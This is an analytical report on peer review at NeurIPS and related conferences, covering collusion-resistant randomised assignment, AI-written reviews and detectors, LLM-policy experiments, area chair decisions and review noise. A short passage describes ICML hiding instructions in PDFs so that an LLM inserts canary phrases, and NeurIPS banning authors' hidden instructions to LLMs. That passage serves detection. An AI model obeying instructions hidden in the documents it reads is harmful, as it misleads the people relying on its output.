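Organisers who can't identify colluders can still make it harder for them to succeed. In 2020, Jecmen and colleagues proposed capping the probability that any particular reviewer is assigned any particular paper. The software first calculates the probabilities that give the highest expected total score under this cap. It then randomly draws one assignment using those probabilities, while ensuring that every paper has enough reviewers and no reviewer has too many papers.

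In the three-paper example, a cap of 50% rules out any fixed assignment. One of the best solutions is to toss a coin between two:

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 1 | 1.8 |
| Tails | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 2 | 1.6 |

The cap lowers the expected total from 1.9 to 1.7, a loss of about 11%. Jecmen and colleagues found a similar loss on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, where a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total.

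The cap holds no matter how someone manipulates bids or profiles. It also limits "torpedo reviewing", in which a reviewer seeks out a paper to get it rejected. But a collusion ring that wants ten particular reviewer-paper pairings can still expect to get up to five of them. Two colluders on the same paper are more dangerous than one, so the researchers also developed a version that keeps reviewers from the same institution or region off the same paper.

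### The 2024 experiment

NeurIPS first used randomised assignment in 2024. The method, Perturbed Maximization, comes from *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023). It keeps the cap on each paper-reviewer pair's probability, but each further increase in that probability adds less to the score the software maximises. The software therefore spreads probability among reviewers where this lowers match quality only slightly.

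For example, the total score can use *x* − 0.25*x*² in place of the probability *x*. If a paper needs one reviewer and two candidates score 1.0 and 0.9, the first has a 58% chance of getting it and the second has a 42% chance. If they score 1.0 and 0.2, the first is certain to get it unless a cap prevents this.

The team tried four settings and drew three assignments from each. Every setting took about four hours on a server with 112 processor cores. Extra constraints kept the randomness from adding many poor matches, and the organisers picked one of the 12 assignments for the conference. Xu and colleagues then ran the old method on the same data for comparison:

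| | Old method | Randomised method |
|---|---|---|
| Total match score | 100% | 98% |
| Highest probability of any pair | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Highest probability for each paper, on average | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pairs that could occur | 62,916 | 191,266 |

With 15,671 submissions, the old method would have given each paper about four fixed reviewers. The new method drew each paper's reviewers from about 12 candidates. The 2% loss is probably less serious than it looks, because the scores are unreliable when two candidates are close.

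The randomness also gave only modest protection against collusion. The average paper's most likely reviewer still had an 86% chance of being assigned to it, and a colluder who became the top match for a paper could be assigned to it up to 90% of the time. The published figures imply that two independent random assignments would share about 63% of their reviewer-paper pairs. The organisers had chosen a moderate amount of randomness because this was the first attempt.

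The experiment compared only predicted match scores, so it could not show whether authors got better or worse reviews, or whether fewer colluders succeeded. To find out, NeurIPS would have to assign some papers by each method and compare the reviews.

### Less reliance on bids in 2025

The 2025 program chairs responded to collusion rings and fake accounts by giving bids less weight and relying more on OpenReview's matching system. NeurIPS acknowledged that this "likely introduced different types of noise" into the reviews and left the chairs with more calibration work, but considered the trade-off important. The chairs did not report how much less weight they gave bids or how match quality changed. Bids still counted, and NeurIPS called them an important input in its 2025 reviewer guidelines.

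The change probably weakened collusion rings that depended on bidding. It would do less against an impostor, who can get a high text score without bidding by posing as a researcher whose publications closely match the paper. Colluders can also reword a paper to resemble a partner's work.

Honest reviewers are also worse off, especially the many newcomers in 2025, because their bids are often the best evidence of what they can review. Papers on new topics are harder to match for the same reason, since the people who understand them may not have published on them yet.

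Outsiders could check the confidence scores of published reviews for signs of worse matching. If confidence fell between 2024 and 2025 among reviewers with similar experience, weaker matches would be a likely cause. But few reviews of rejected papers are public, so the comparison would miss most cases in which a poor match led to a rejection.

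## Reviews and discussions under load, including AI-written reviews

A reviewer who received four NeurIPS papers on 29 May 2025 had five weeks to review them, alongside a job or a degree. Reading a paper's nine pages is the smaller part of a careful review. If the main result is a theorem, the reviewer has to follow the proof, which is often in an appendix. If it is an experiment, the reviewer has to judge whether the comparison was fair, which may require the code. A reviewer who thinks the idea is old has to find the earlier paper, because NeurIPS asks for references to support that objection.

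### Checks that reviewers can skip

Reviewers don't have to read appendices or code, and NeurIPS recommends that those who run code use an isolated system in case it contains security vulnerabilities. The review form has a question about whether a paper cites relevant earlier work, but none about whether the cited works exist.

A reviewer who is short of time can skip checking the appendix proofs, code and reference list and still submit a complete form. Reviewers probably skip these checks first, since an area chair can't easily tell from a review that they weren't done, whereas a missing summary is obvious.

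Some reviewers give part of this work to an LLM. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,486 reviewers and chairs of ICML 2026. Of the reviewers who had used an LLM, 66.5% used it to understand the paper and 37.5% to review related work. Among reviewers whom ICML allowed limited LLM use, 40.7% used one to check technical correctness. The survey can't show whether they would otherwise have done these checks themselves or skipped them.

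Reviewers also miss errors in the part of the paper they are supposed to read. In an experiment at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024, researchers wrote a paper and three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, according to slides posted by NeurIPS. Kim and colleagues report that only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. The experiment predates the 2025 review cycle, so that year's volume cannot be the only cause of poor checking.

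### Length, confidence and time

The NeurIPS program chairs' account of the 2025 process doesn't report how long reviews were, how many were late or how confident reviewers were. As a rough comparison, ICML 2026 reviews averaged about 3,600 characters, or some 550 words, for papers under the more permissive LLM policy, and mean confidence was about 3.6 out of 5. On NeurIPS's scale, that would fall between "fairly confident", without a careful check of the details, and "confident, but not absolutely certain". One year's averages can't show whether reviewing is getting worse.

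Review length and reviewer confidence are weak indicators of quality. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. They also cite a study that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the objective quality of their reviews, judged by criteria such as the absence of false claims. If NeurIPS reviews grew longer in 2025, the cause could be greater care or more LLM text.

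NeurIPS gave reviewers 34 days in 2025 and 27 days in 2026, when the main track had 42% more submissions. (The 2026 dates come from the guidelines of the Evaluations and Datasets track, which NeurIPS says follows the main track's timeline.) ICLR 2026 gave each reviewer two weeks to review five papers, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which summarises a report in *Nature*.

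### Scores raised to end an exchange

In the discussion stage, NeurIPS asks reviewers to read all the other reviews of their assigned papers and the authors' reply to each one. Each reply could be up to 10,000 characters long, so a reviewer with four papers, each with four reviews, could receive 160,000 characters of replies, or about 25,000 words. Reviewers had one week to discuss the replies with the authors.

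In 2025 the program chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the back-and-forth with authors, but were silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair. The chairs suspect that authors are putting more effort into their rebuttals and tiring reviewers out. They call this a new source of noise but do not say how often it happened.

Reviewers distort a paper's average score when they raise their own scores just to end the discussion. Suppose Papers A and B have four reviewers each. After reading the replies, two reviewers of Paper A still think it deserves a 3 (borderline reject), but they change their scores to 4 (borderline accept) to stop the messages, which raises the paper's average by 0.5. One reviewer of Paper B is also unconvinced but keeps the score at 3.

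| | Reviewers' real opinions | Real average | Recorded scores | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.50 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| Paper B | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.75 | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.75 |

The reviewers prefer Paper B, but Paper A has the higher recorded average. Paper A's apparent unanimous support also makes it harder for an AC to reject. The AC can correct for this if the two reviewers say they still have doubts, but otherwise may never learn that the paper was in dispute.

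An AC who ignored every score increase made during the discussion would penalise authors who really had answered a criticism. If three in ten one-point increases are insincere, the average increase reflects a real change of 0.7 points, but the AC doesn't know which increases to discount. Insincere increases also reward authors who keep writing, since they are more likely to wear a reviewer down.

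The initial meta-review that NeurIPS added in 2026 may shorten discussions between authors and reviewers, because authors have less reason to argue with each reviewer over every point. For papers that need clarification, the area chair uses it to list the questions that would decide the outcome and to tell authors which requests to ignore, such as unreasonable demands for more experiments. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, the area chair should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer all the listed questions successfully.

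ICLR had a more serious problem with score changes in its 2026 cycle. During the discussion period, someone used a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and ACs for many submissions. ICLR then received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment that left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. The organisers froze the discussion, restored all scores to their pre-rebuttal values and gave each paper a new AC, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. They later found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it does not show that individual papers got the decisions they otherwise would have.

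### Pangram's survey of ICLR 2026

The best-known figures on AI-written reviews come from the same ICLR cycle. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of unusually verbose reviews that asked for non-standard statistical analyses, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025). He offered a reward to anyone who scanned the submissions and reviews for AI text. Pangram accepted and analysed 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews.

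Pangram judged 15,899 reviews (21%) to be fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The papers contained less AI text. According to Emi, 61% were mostly human-written and 9% had more than half their text flagged, which would be about 1,750 papers. Several hundred papers appeared to be fully AI-generated. The survey left out some such papers that ICLR had already desk-rejected and removed from OpenReview.

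The company extracted the text of each paper from the PDF, removed the formatting so that it could not trigger false positives, and ran its usual detector. For the reviews it used a newer model, EditLens, which classifies a text as fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated.

To check for false positives, Pangram ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The model labelled 12 of more than 10,000 reviews as AI-edited to some degree and none as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today. With none in 10,000 wrongly labelled fully AI-generated, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would wrongly label about 23 of the 75,800 reviews from 2026, so mistakes on purely human writing can't explain the result.

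Pangram sells the detector, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and Emi ends the post by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But ICLR publishes its reviews, so other researchers can test the claim.

### Which reviews the 21% includes

An independent test supports Pangram's results on human and fully AI-generated reviews but raises doubts about its results on reviews written partly with AI. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. They then tested five detectors, including the commercial version of EditLens.

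Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and 98.3% of those that an LLM had written without human input. Some of the human reviews may have been in its training data, which would make the first result look better than it should. It also labelled as AI-generated 3.1% of the reviews that an LLM had only polished. If reviewers had written all 75,800 ICLR reviews themselves and had an LLM polish them in the same careful way, Pangram would have flagged about 2,350. That is 15% of the number it reported, so careful polishing alone can't account for the 21%.

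Reviews that an LLM expands from a person's notes are the larger uncertainty. In one test, an LLM took the key points of a human review, about 163 words on average, and expanded them to about 679 words. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the harder examples of this kind as AI-generated and only 5.8% as mixed. A reviewer who reads a paper, notes four problems and asks ChatGPT to write them up would therefore probably count towards the 21%, as would a reviewer who never opened the paper. If the instructions are careless, an LLM that also receives the paper may add its own criticisms while "polishing" the draft, which makes the two cases harder to distinguish.

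Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. The figure is better understood as an estimate of how many reviews were worded largely by an LLM, and as a rough upper limit on how many reviewers let an LLM judge the paper for them.

Emi argues that reviewers also let LLMs judge the papers, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Scores averaged about 4.4 in fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 in fully human ones. Emi reasons that the averages should have been the same if reviewers had used LLMs only to rephrase their opinions. That doesn't follow, since people who use LLMs may be more lenient reviewers to begin with, or may have received better papers. An LLM's tendency to flatter could also have raised the scores, but comparing finished reviews can't separate these explanations.

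### How ICLR responded

ICLR's policy required reviewers to disclose any LLM use and made them responsible for the result. After the survey attracted attention, ICLR said in November 2025 that it would use detectors only to find cases for area chairs and senior area chairs to examine. ICLR could desk-reject the papers of reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or hallucinated references.

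The ICLR organisers ran two detectors on every review and told ACs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. ACs could consider this when reporting low-quality reviews, much as they would consider a review's extreme shortness. ICLR did not want to penalise reviewers who made reasonable judgments and used an LLM to help with the writing. Reviewers whom ACs repeatedly reported for poor reviews were to be removed from the reviewer pool. The organisers did not include the number of flagged reviews in their retrospective, so it cannot be used to check the 21% figure.

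### The rules at NeurIPS 2025

Pangram's survey covers a different conference, later in the year, with different rules and less time for each review, so it does not measure NeurIPS 2025. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that LLMs may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences, including NeurIPS 2023. This range is a share of text, not of reviews, and the NeurIPS data predate the 2025 submission volume by two years.

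In 2025 NeurIPS told reviewers not to share a submission or its code with any LLM. They could not, for instance, paste in a paper's method and ask whether it was sound. They could still use an LLM to understand a general concept, such as how diffusion models work, or to check the grammar and phrasing of their own reviews. NeurIPS urged caution with grammar checks because even a draft review can reveal unpublished results.

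The finished text gives little evidence of whether a reviewer followed these rules. A detector may flag a review that an LLM polished with permission, and it may miss one by a reviewer who uploaded the paper, read the LLM's criticisms and rewrote them by hand. Saha and colleagues put the number of reviews at NeurIPS 2025 at over 75,000, or about 3.5 per submission. A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of them would produce about 2,250 false accusations. A complete ban is easier to enforce with a detector, because organisers don't have to distinguish polishing from drafting, but Pangram would still have missed 74.7% of the polished reviews in the harder part of the test.

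### Two policies at ICML 2026

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. For 2026, it adopted two policies because it expected any single rule to alienate a large part of the community. The conservative policy banned LLMs throughout reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper, find its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

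Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and about half accepted either. This let the organisers assign some policies at random, and Kim and colleagues used the random assignment to run two comparisons.

To compare papers, the researchers took the 16,877 whose authors allowed LLM use and switched a random tenth to the conservative policy. To compare reviewers, they randomly gave one of the two policies to 1,920 people who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. They then looked at the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group, so that differences between papers could not affect the result.

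| Comparison | Outcome | Conservative | Permissive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | −0.5 points |
| Papers | Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | about 0.01 |
| Papers | Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 250 |
| Reviewers, same paper | Score (1 to 6) | | | 0.002 |
| Reviewers, same paper | Review length (characters) | | | 199 |

ICML received 24,661 submissions, including position papers, but the score difference of 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071) comes from only 940 papers. The policies therefore made almost no difference to average scores, and the permissive one led to slightly longer reviews.

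### Reviewers who broke the rules

The experiment compared reviewers by the policy ICML assigned them, but many did not follow it. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. The true rates may be higher, because the survey excluded people ICML had caught and overrepresented reviewers who had won its top award.

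ICML caught far fewer, flagging about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews. The organisers hid instructions in each PDF under the conservative policy, telling an LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers desk-rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers. False accusations are very unlikely with this method, but it works only if the reviewer uploads the marked PDF, the LLM follows the hidden instructions and the phrases survive into the review.

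Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses of LLMs often cited time pressure, too many papers or uncertainty about the rules. Of all those who had used an LLM, 76.3% said that it saved time and 76.2% that it improved their reviews, although 12.5% said that reviewing took longer. These figures are self-reported, and Kim and colleagues warn that people can overestimate the benefits of AI.

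Of the 160 ACs who answered, 75 had used an LLM, and one of the most common purposes was to combine different reviewers' views. ICML had given ACs no specific guidance on this.

### What the null result leaves open

Because so many reviewers ignored their policy, the experiment says less about LLM use itself than about the rules. Pangram classified 48.2% of the sampled reviews from the conservative group as human-written and 35.4% of those from the permissive group. If that gap of about 13 percentage points is the real difference in LLM use, and all of the policy's effect came through it, the upper limit of 0.071 for the policies would correspond to an effect of LLM use of

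0.071 ÷ 0.128 ≈ 0.55 points.

The experiment could not then rule out that using an LLM raises a score by half a point on the six-point scale, or lowers it by about as much. The survey suggests a much larger gap in LLM use, 91.5% against 22.5%, which would reduce the upper limit to about 0.1 points. The relevant limit depends on which kind of use matters, because the survey counts even slight use, while Pangram often labels reviews polished with an LLM as human.

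Equal scores also do not mean equally good reviews. Suppose one paper is sound and another has a fatal flaw. A careful reviewer gives them 5 and 2, and a careless one gives them 2 and 5. Their scores have the same average and spread, but the careless reviewer recommends accepting the flawed paper. Scores will also agree if reviewers under both policies overlook the same flaw. To detect either problem, researchers need papers whose flaws they already know, as in the experiment with 79 reviews.

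Kim and colleagues asked ACs to rate the reviews. In the comparison of papers, ACs rated reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The difference halved when the researchers adjusted for length and vanished in the comparison of reviewers on the same paper. Since people tend to rate longer reviews more highly, the ratings are weak evidence that LLMs improved anything. They are also weak evidence of harm, and the results do not support the fear that allowing limited LLM use would noticeably inflate scores.

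The study does not test reviews written entirely by an LLM, which both policies prohibited, so its results are compatible with the higher scores Pangram found in fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS is testing the use of LLMs by reviewers in its 2026 main track. Reviewers may use only an LLM that the conference provides through OpenReview, and only on papers where they have permission. The Evaluations and Datasets track is not part of the test and bans LLMs from reviewing, according to NeurIPS.

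Reviewers and authors must consent to take part in the experiment. For each paper, the participating reviewer is randomly assigned to work without an LLM, with an LLM and minimal guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group the reviewer was in. NeurIPS planned to record everything reviewers typed and everything the LLM answered, replacing all names with random codes.

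This should fill one gap in the ICML study, which had to rely on detectors and reviewers' memories to learn how people used LLMs. The same person can also review some papers with help and others without it, so differences between lenient and strict reviewers matter less. However, the records do not cover outside tools, and a participant in the unassisted condition could still open ChatGPT in another window. Review quality is again measured by ACs' ratings, which may favour longer reviews.

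NeurIPS also warns in its handbook that authors may have adjusted their papers to get favourable responses from an LLM. The organisers forbid hidden instructions to the LLM, but they call ordinary wording chosen for the same purpose a gray zone. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results yet.

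## How decisions were made and how much chance they contain

After the discussions of August 2025, area chairs had to turn each paper's reviews into a recommendation. NeurIPS's guidelines set no cut-off score. NeurIPS asked area chairs to be decisive about borderline papers, which excite nobody but have no major problem that anyone has found, because these make up much of the work. It also asked them to correct for biases in the reviews, such as those against unfashionable subjects or new approaches that do not yet beat the best existing methods.

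If the reviewers could not agree, the area chair had to read the paper carefully and discuss it with the senior area chair. An area chair who wanted to overrule unanimous reviewers was advised to get another review first.

### Calibration in 2025

Given the same reviews, two area chairs may decide differently because one is stricter. The chairs try to even out such differences through calibration. In the last week of August, each senior area chair went through the recommendations with their area chairs. NeurIPS suggested that senior area chairs also bring area chairs together in pairs or groups to compare standards, after checking for conflicts of interest.

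The program chairs used several signals to find decisions that needed a closer look. When reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair (AC), the program chairs often relied on whether the AC and the senior area chair (SAC) agreed, according to NeurIPS. Many ACs argued for papers that reviewers doubted, and the program chairs often followed their lead. Other ACs found serious problems that reviewers had missed. In those cases, the program chairs asked SACs to check that the evidence was convincing, and some papers with high scores were then rejected.

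For example, a paper might have scores of 5, 5, 4 and 4, but the area chair notices that some of its test data also appeared in the training data. If the senior area chair agrees, the paper is rejected. Another paper might have 4, 3, 3 and 3 because three reviewers wanted an experiment that the area chair considers irrelevant. If the senior area chair agrees, it can be accepted.

The chairs reviewed many of the outliers themselves but did not have time for all of them. They report that accepted papers were generally consistent with the reviewers' impressions.

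Requiring an AC and an SAC to agree protects authors from one careless or biased AC. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the decision was right, because an SAC with more than a hundred papers depends heavily on the AC's account of each. It also doesn't show whether another AC and SAC would have reached the same decision.

### Scores and outcomes that authors reported

On the forum CSPaper, root (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, collected scores and decisions that authors had posted online. Some examples:

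| Scores | Average | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.75 | Some accepted, some rejected |
| 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.50 | Some spotlights, some rejected |
| 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.25 | Rejected |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | Accepted |
| 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.75 | Some accepted, some rejected |
| 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3.50 | Accepted (one report) |
| 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.25 | Accepted (one report) |

These reports show what authors were angry about, but not how often it happened. An author whose paper was rejected despite high scores has much more reason to post than one whose result matched the reviews. The program chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores to end a discussion but remained critical in private, so an area chair may have had good reason to reject a paper that looked unanimously supported.

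### Objections that authors could not answer

Authors could write to reviewers until 6 August. If the area chair (AC) found a problem while writing the meta-review two weeks later, the authors usually first heard of it with the decision on 18 September. ACs had to tell authors when they had used information that was not in the reviews, but this did not give authors a chance to respond.

Some authors asked why they could not reply. The program chairs answered that allowing replies fairly would add weeks to the schedule and derail conference planning. They also declined to revisit individual decisions that might look wrong in retrospect, because everyone had worked with limited time.

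This is a good argument against another round of replies for every paper, but it is less convincing for papers where one new objection decided the outcome. The 2025 guidelines already allowed ACs to start a further discussion with authors after the rebuttal, so an AC could have asked about a suspected error but did not have to.

One rejected author in root's collection, with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4, said the area chair had criticised the paper's "8 environments" when it had only four. If that is accurate, a one-sentence reply could have corrected the mistake and might have affected the decision.

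### The 2026 area chair pilot

The initial meta-reviews that NeurIPS added in 2026 moved part of the AC's judgment to before the rebuttal. ACs wrote them between 13 and 22 July, according to the timeline of NeurIPS (2026), and both authors and reviewers could see them. NeurIPS expected three kinds:

- **Probably accept.** The reviewers agree that the paper is good, and the authors only need to deal with minor questions and corrections.
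- **Probably reject.** The reviewers and the AC share deep concerns. The authors can succeed only by showing that the reviewers grossly misunderstood the paper, and listing more of its strengths will not help.
- **Undecided.** The AC lists the critical concerns, such as a possibly incorrect proof or a missing comparison. NeurIPS expected this to be the most common kind.

NeurIPS told area chairs that they were "effectively making a promise to the authors" about what would happen next. An area chair could still reject a paper if the answers were insufficient, but raising a new objection in August would break that promise. The pilot therefore addresses the 2025 complaint without adding a second rebuttal, but it works only if area chairs find the important problems by July.

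An area chair with 13 papers, the 2025 average, would have had only ten days to study them and write 13 initial meta-reviews. NeurIPS expected this to save time later, because the final meta-review would often be a quick edit of the first.

The early verdict could also make a decision depend more on one person. If an AC wrongly decides that a missing experiment is critical, reviewers who had not thought of it may treat it as the main question, and their later agreement with the AC is no longer independent evidence. The AC might also leave a real flaw out of the verdict, and the authors would then have no reason to address it.

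NeurIPS also tried to give each AC papers from a single subject area in 2026, and planned discussions before the deadline in which ACs would agree on standards for their fields. These changes should make similar papers easier to compare, but they could also let standards diverge between fields unless the program chairs compare decisions across them.

### The dispute over venue space

In 2025 some SACs said they had been told to reject good papers because the conference had too little room. Zhong cites LinkedIn posts in which two SACs, Ahmad Beirami and Atlas Wang, objected to rejecting papers for this reason.

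The numbers come from less direct sources. *When Acceptance Isn't Enough*, a CSPaper post by Sylvia, quotes an anonymous SAC as saying that about 400 papers were rejected although reviewers and ACs had approved them. The post also says that Zeynep Akata, another SAC, protested against "arbitrarily rejecting 400 papers". Next to this is an estimate that 300 to 400 papers recommended by ACs "will need to be rejected". The estimate sounds more like a message from the organisers to SACs than one SAC's own count, but the post does not identify it as such.

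After the decisions, the program chairs wrote that they had to keep capacity in mind and had been open about this with senior area chairs. But they said calibration produced a "comfortably lower number" of accepted papers than the venue could hold, so space had played a "negligible role" compared with scientific merit.

Both accounts could be accurate. The estimate of 300 to 400 was a forecast of rejections, while the chairs describe the final total. If SACs became stricter after a warning about space, the warning itself could have pushed the total below capacity, leaving the chairs with room to spare.

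The acceptance rate doesn't settle the question. With 300 to 400 more papers, NeurIPS would have accepted 25.9% to 26.4% of submissions instead of 24.5%. The rate was 25.8% in 2024, so a cut of roughly this size would explain the drop. But a change of about one percentage point can have other causes, and SACs and program chairs always reject some papers that ACs recommended during calibration. To resolve the dispute, NeurIPS would need to publish how many such papers they rejected in 2024 and 2025, what SACs were told about space, and how many papers the venue could hold.

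### From one site to three

The second site in Mexico City could not have solved a shortage of this size. NeurIPS (2025) announced it in response to rapidly rising attendance and some people's difficulty getting visas. It had room for about 500 people and 240 posters (NeurIPS, 2025). That many posters would cover less than 5% of the accepted main-track papers, and fewer papers than SACs were reportedly asked to cut.

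The 2026 conference runs in Sydney until 12 December and in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December, according to NeurIPS. Each accepted paper guarantees one registration, for its presenting author. NeurIPS (2026) collected authors' preferred locations before the decisions but promised that they would not affect acceptance. It assigned papers to sites afterwards, using a partly random draw if a site was full.

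NeurIPS acknowledges that space limits the number of workshops. It accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for 2026, and the acceptance rate ranged from 21.5% in Sydney to 25.4% in Paris, partly because the venues had different numbers of rooms (NeurIPS, 2026). This limit is hard to avoid because a workshop needs a room for a day, whereas a paper needs only a poster board for one session and could be published without one.

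### The same papers before two committees

Even with unlimited space, whether a paper was accepted would depend partly on who reviewed it. NeurIPS has measured this twice by having two separate committees review the same random sample of papers.

Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, ran the first experiment that year, when the conference received 1,678 submissions. They describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They had two committees review the same 170 papers, of which 166 completed the process. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors answered each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not.

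The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers 882 papers, each with two area chairs, two senior area chairs and two sets of reviewers. This time the area chairs did not know about the duplicates either.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
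| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

(The 580 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.)

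The committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The first figure is lower because most papers are rejected, and the committees usually agreed on those. In 2021, out of every 100 papers, both committees accepted 11 and both rejected 66. Each accepted another 11 or 12 that the other rejected.

The "half" figure is much less certain for 2014 because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also have accepted between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. The 2021 result is more precise and almost the same.

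Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. ACs in 2021 could mark a recommendation as one they would not mind seeing changed. If disagreements involving these recommendations count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed ACs and SACs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the respondent thought the other committee was right. These answers cover only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and the people who replied may have been more diligent than those who did not.

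Not every case was close. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

Some authors put more effort into the copy with better scores, which may have slightly distorted the experiment's result. For 50 papers, they answered only that copy's reviews. Committees accepted duplicated papers 22.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for other papers.

### Why greater selectivity means more chance

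The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 for a talk or a spotlight and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how often the committees would have disagreed if the conference had accepted fewer papers or more:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Turned down by the other committee | If decisions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
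| Only talks and spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Without the weakest posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| As in 2021 | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| With the strongest rejected papers | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The committees did only 8% better than chance at choosing talks and spotlights, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. This may be partly because chairs choose these papers for broad interest as well as quality, and broad interest is more a matter of taste. Accepting a third of papers instead of a quarter would not have improved the committees' performance relative to chance, but fewer good papers would have been rejected through bad luck.

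A conference that accepted the same number of papers while submissions doubled would move up this table. NeurIPS has avoided that so far by accepting about a quarter of submissions every year.

### A model of the noise

A simple model explains why committees disagree so often and how much additional reviews would help. Suppose that each paper has a quality, *q*, which all reviewers would agree on if they made no errors. Each reviewer's score is

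score = *q* + *e*,

where *e* is that reviewer's error, or noise. It includes carelessness, but also taste and differences in expertise. The scale is chosen so that quality has a variance of 1 across papers. The errors are independent and have variance *v*.

Averaging *n* reviews leaves *q* unchanged but divides the variance of the error by *n*. The average score therefore has a variance of 1 + *v*/*n*. A second committee's average has the same variance, and the only thing the two averages share is *q*, so their covariance is 1. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

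correlation = 1 / (1 + *v*/*n*).

In 2014 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. Arbuzov and colleagues, who use the model to simulate reforms of peer review, match this with *v* = 2.45 and three reviews per paper:

1 / (1 + 2.45/3) ≈ 0.55.

The variance of one reviewer's noise is about two and a half times the variance in quality. With these values and the 2025 acceptance rate, a second committee would accept 50.5% of the papers the first committee accepted. That figure is very close to what both experiments found, although the model was not fitted to match it.

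In the model, a paper better than 84% of submissions (one standard deviation above average) has only a 53% chance of acceptance with three reviews. It belongs in the top quarter, but an unlucky set of reviewers can easily push its average score below the cutoff. An average paper, which should be rejected, has a 15% chance of acceptance.

The effect of a fourth review follows from the same formula:

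| Reviews per paper | Correlation between committees | Accepted papers a second committee would also accept | Reviews needed for 21,575 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 37% | 21,575 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 45% | 43,150 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 50.5% | 64,725 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 55% | 86,300 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 58% | 107,875 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 65% | 172,600 |

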